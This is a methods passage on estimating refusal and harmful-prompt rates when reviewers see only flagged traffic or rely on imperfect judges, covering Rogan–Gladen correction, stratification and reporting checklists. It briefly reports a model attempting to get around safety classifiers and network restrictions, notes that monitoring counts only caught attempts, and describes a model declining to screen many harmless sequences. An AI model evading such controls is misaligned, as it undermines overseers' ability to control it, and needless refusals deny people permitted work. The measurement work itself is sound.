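Weighting cannot correct for prompts that had no chance of selection. If reviewers never look at prompts with a score below 0.1, they have no labels from that group to weight, and the results apply only to prompts that score 0.1 or more. A new jailbreak that scores below 0.1 would be missing from both the count of harmful prompts and the count of misses.

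### Reviewing only what was flagged

The most common case is reviewing only flagged traffic. In the example, the reviewers would learn that 12% of flags are correct, but not how many harmful prompts got through. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed the same problem in medicine in 1983. Doctors are more likely to order a definitive examination for patients with a positive test, so a study of only the examined patients overstates how much disease the test detects. Begg and Greenes corrected for this by taking the disease rate among examined patients with each test result and applying it to all patients with that result. The correction works if the decision to examine a patient depends only on the test result and other recorded facts, and if doctors examine some patients with each result.

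The same limit applies to rates from monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure includes only the attempts that monitoring caught, so the true rate could be higher.

Researchers also validate judges this way. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias tests, a filter searched responses for refusal phrases, and a person checked all 67 responses it flagged in one dataset. Of these, 63 were refusals, a precision of 94% (interval 85% to 98%). The other four were long, substantive answers that contained one of the phrases. Checking only flagged responses can't reveal refusals that are worded differently.

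Keyword filters can miss many refusals. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which tests ways to alter a model's behaviour through its internal activity, compares a keyword filter with an independent judge on 80 refusals and 80 other responses. The filter flagged 47 responses, of which 46 were refusals (98% precision). It missed the other 34 refusals (42.5%), mostly because they contained no standard refusal phrase.

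Sometimes the system being tested gives no verdict. In *BioFirewall* (2026), language models screened 100 stand-ins for toxin sequences and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to screen 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, so its hit rate is based on only 43 items and its false-alarm rate on 63. If it had flagged 39 of those 43, its hit rate would be 91%. Over all 100 toxin stand-ins, the hit rate would then be 39% if an operator let the declined sequences through and 96% if the operator blocked them. Blocking them would also make the false-alarm rate at least 37% over all 100 harmless sequences.

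### Correcting for judge errors

Even with a verdict on every response, an imperfect judge distorts the rate. Let t be the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and f the share of other responses that it wrongly labels as refusals. The observed rate is then t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from epidemiology:

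true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

Suppose a judge labels 10% of responses as refusals, detects 90% of true refusals and correctly labels 95% of other responses as non-refusals. The corrected refusal rate is (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 5.9%.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of t and f. If the 5% came from 10 errors on 200 hand-labelled answers, f could plausibly be from 2.7% to 9.0%. The corrected rate would then range from 8.3% down to 1.3%, no matter how many responses the judge had labelled.

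Low refusal rates are especially sensitive to judge errors. If the true rate is 0.1%, a judge that detects 90% of refusals and mislabels 1% of other responses as refusals would produce a measured rate of 1.09%, and about 92% of its refusal labels would be wrong. A person should therefore check every response labeled a refusal and a random sample of the rest.

Overall agreement with human labels isn't enough for the correction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares two automatic judges with three human annotators on responses to XSTest's 450 prompts. WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed with the human consensus 96.3% of the time, and phrase matching agreed 90.0% of the time. Suppose 250 of the responses were answers and 200 were refusals. WildGuard would then have disagreed with the consensus on about 17 responses. If all 17 were answers labelled as refusals, f would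 be almost 7%, and if all were missed refusals, f would be zero. The comparison also leaves out responses the annotators disagreed on, which are probably the hardest for a judge too.

A single correction also fails when the judge's error rate varies by prompt type. Suppose a judge detects 90% of refusals for every prompt type but mislabels 1% of answers to ordinary prompts and 9% of answers to borderline ones, perhaps because answers to borderline prompts contain more warnings. Developers validate the judge on equal numbers of answers to each type and find an f of 5%.

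| | Share of traffic | True refusal rate | Rate the judge reports | Corrected with f = 5% | Corrected with the stratum's own f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 2.0% | 2.8% | −2.6% | 2.0% |
| Borderline | 5% | 20.0% | 25.2% | 23.8% | 20.0% |
| All | 100% | 2.9% | 3.9% | −1.3% | 2.9% |

The overall correction gives an impossible negative rate because the share of borderline prompts is ten times as high in the validation set as in the traffic. Correcting each stratum separately and then weighting the results gives the right answer, provided that errors don't also vary within strata.

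Judges' error rates do vary in practice. In *Look Before You Steer*, the keyword filter agreed with the independent judge on 78.1% of responses overall, but on only 60% and 50% at the two strongest settings, where the model's output often collapsed into repetition. Since half the responses at each setting were refusals, a filter that never flagged anything would also score 50%. For such a filter, t and f are both zero, and no correction is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Mazeika and colleagues measured lower attack success rates when models produced longer outputs, which may be because judges' error rates change with length.

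### What to report

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a language model as the judge in one experiment, labelling all 7,376 responses as compliance, refusal or ambiguous under written criteria with six rulings for edge cases. The researchers first checked the judge on 100 responses, stratified by prompt group and model. That sample is large enough to find problems with the criteria but too small to estimate t and f precisely for each group.

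They also state that ambiguous responses count in the denominator of both rates but never in the numerator. If a model refuses 10 of 100 harmless prompts, answers 70 and gives 20 ambiguous responses, the false-alarm rate under this rule is 10%. It would be 12.5% if the ambiguous responses were excluded and 30% if they counted as refusals. Readers can calculate any of these rates from the three counts.

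To let others reweight a result for their own population, a report should state:

- the target population, including the product, users and dates, and whether the unit is a query, a conversation or a session
- the definition of each stratum, its share of the target population and how the researchers estimated that share
- how they selected prompts within each stratum, with the selection probabilities, any models or scores they used to choose prompts, and any groups they left out
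- the number of harmful and harmless prompts tested in each stratum and the number flagged, not just percentages
- which prompts share a source, a user or an original request, so that others can calculate clustered standard errors
- the system's version, threshold and system prompt, and the number of runs per prompt
- the judge's criteria, with counts of its correct and incorrect labels for each stratum and each system
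- the number of missing and ambiguous verdicts in each class, and how the researchers counted them
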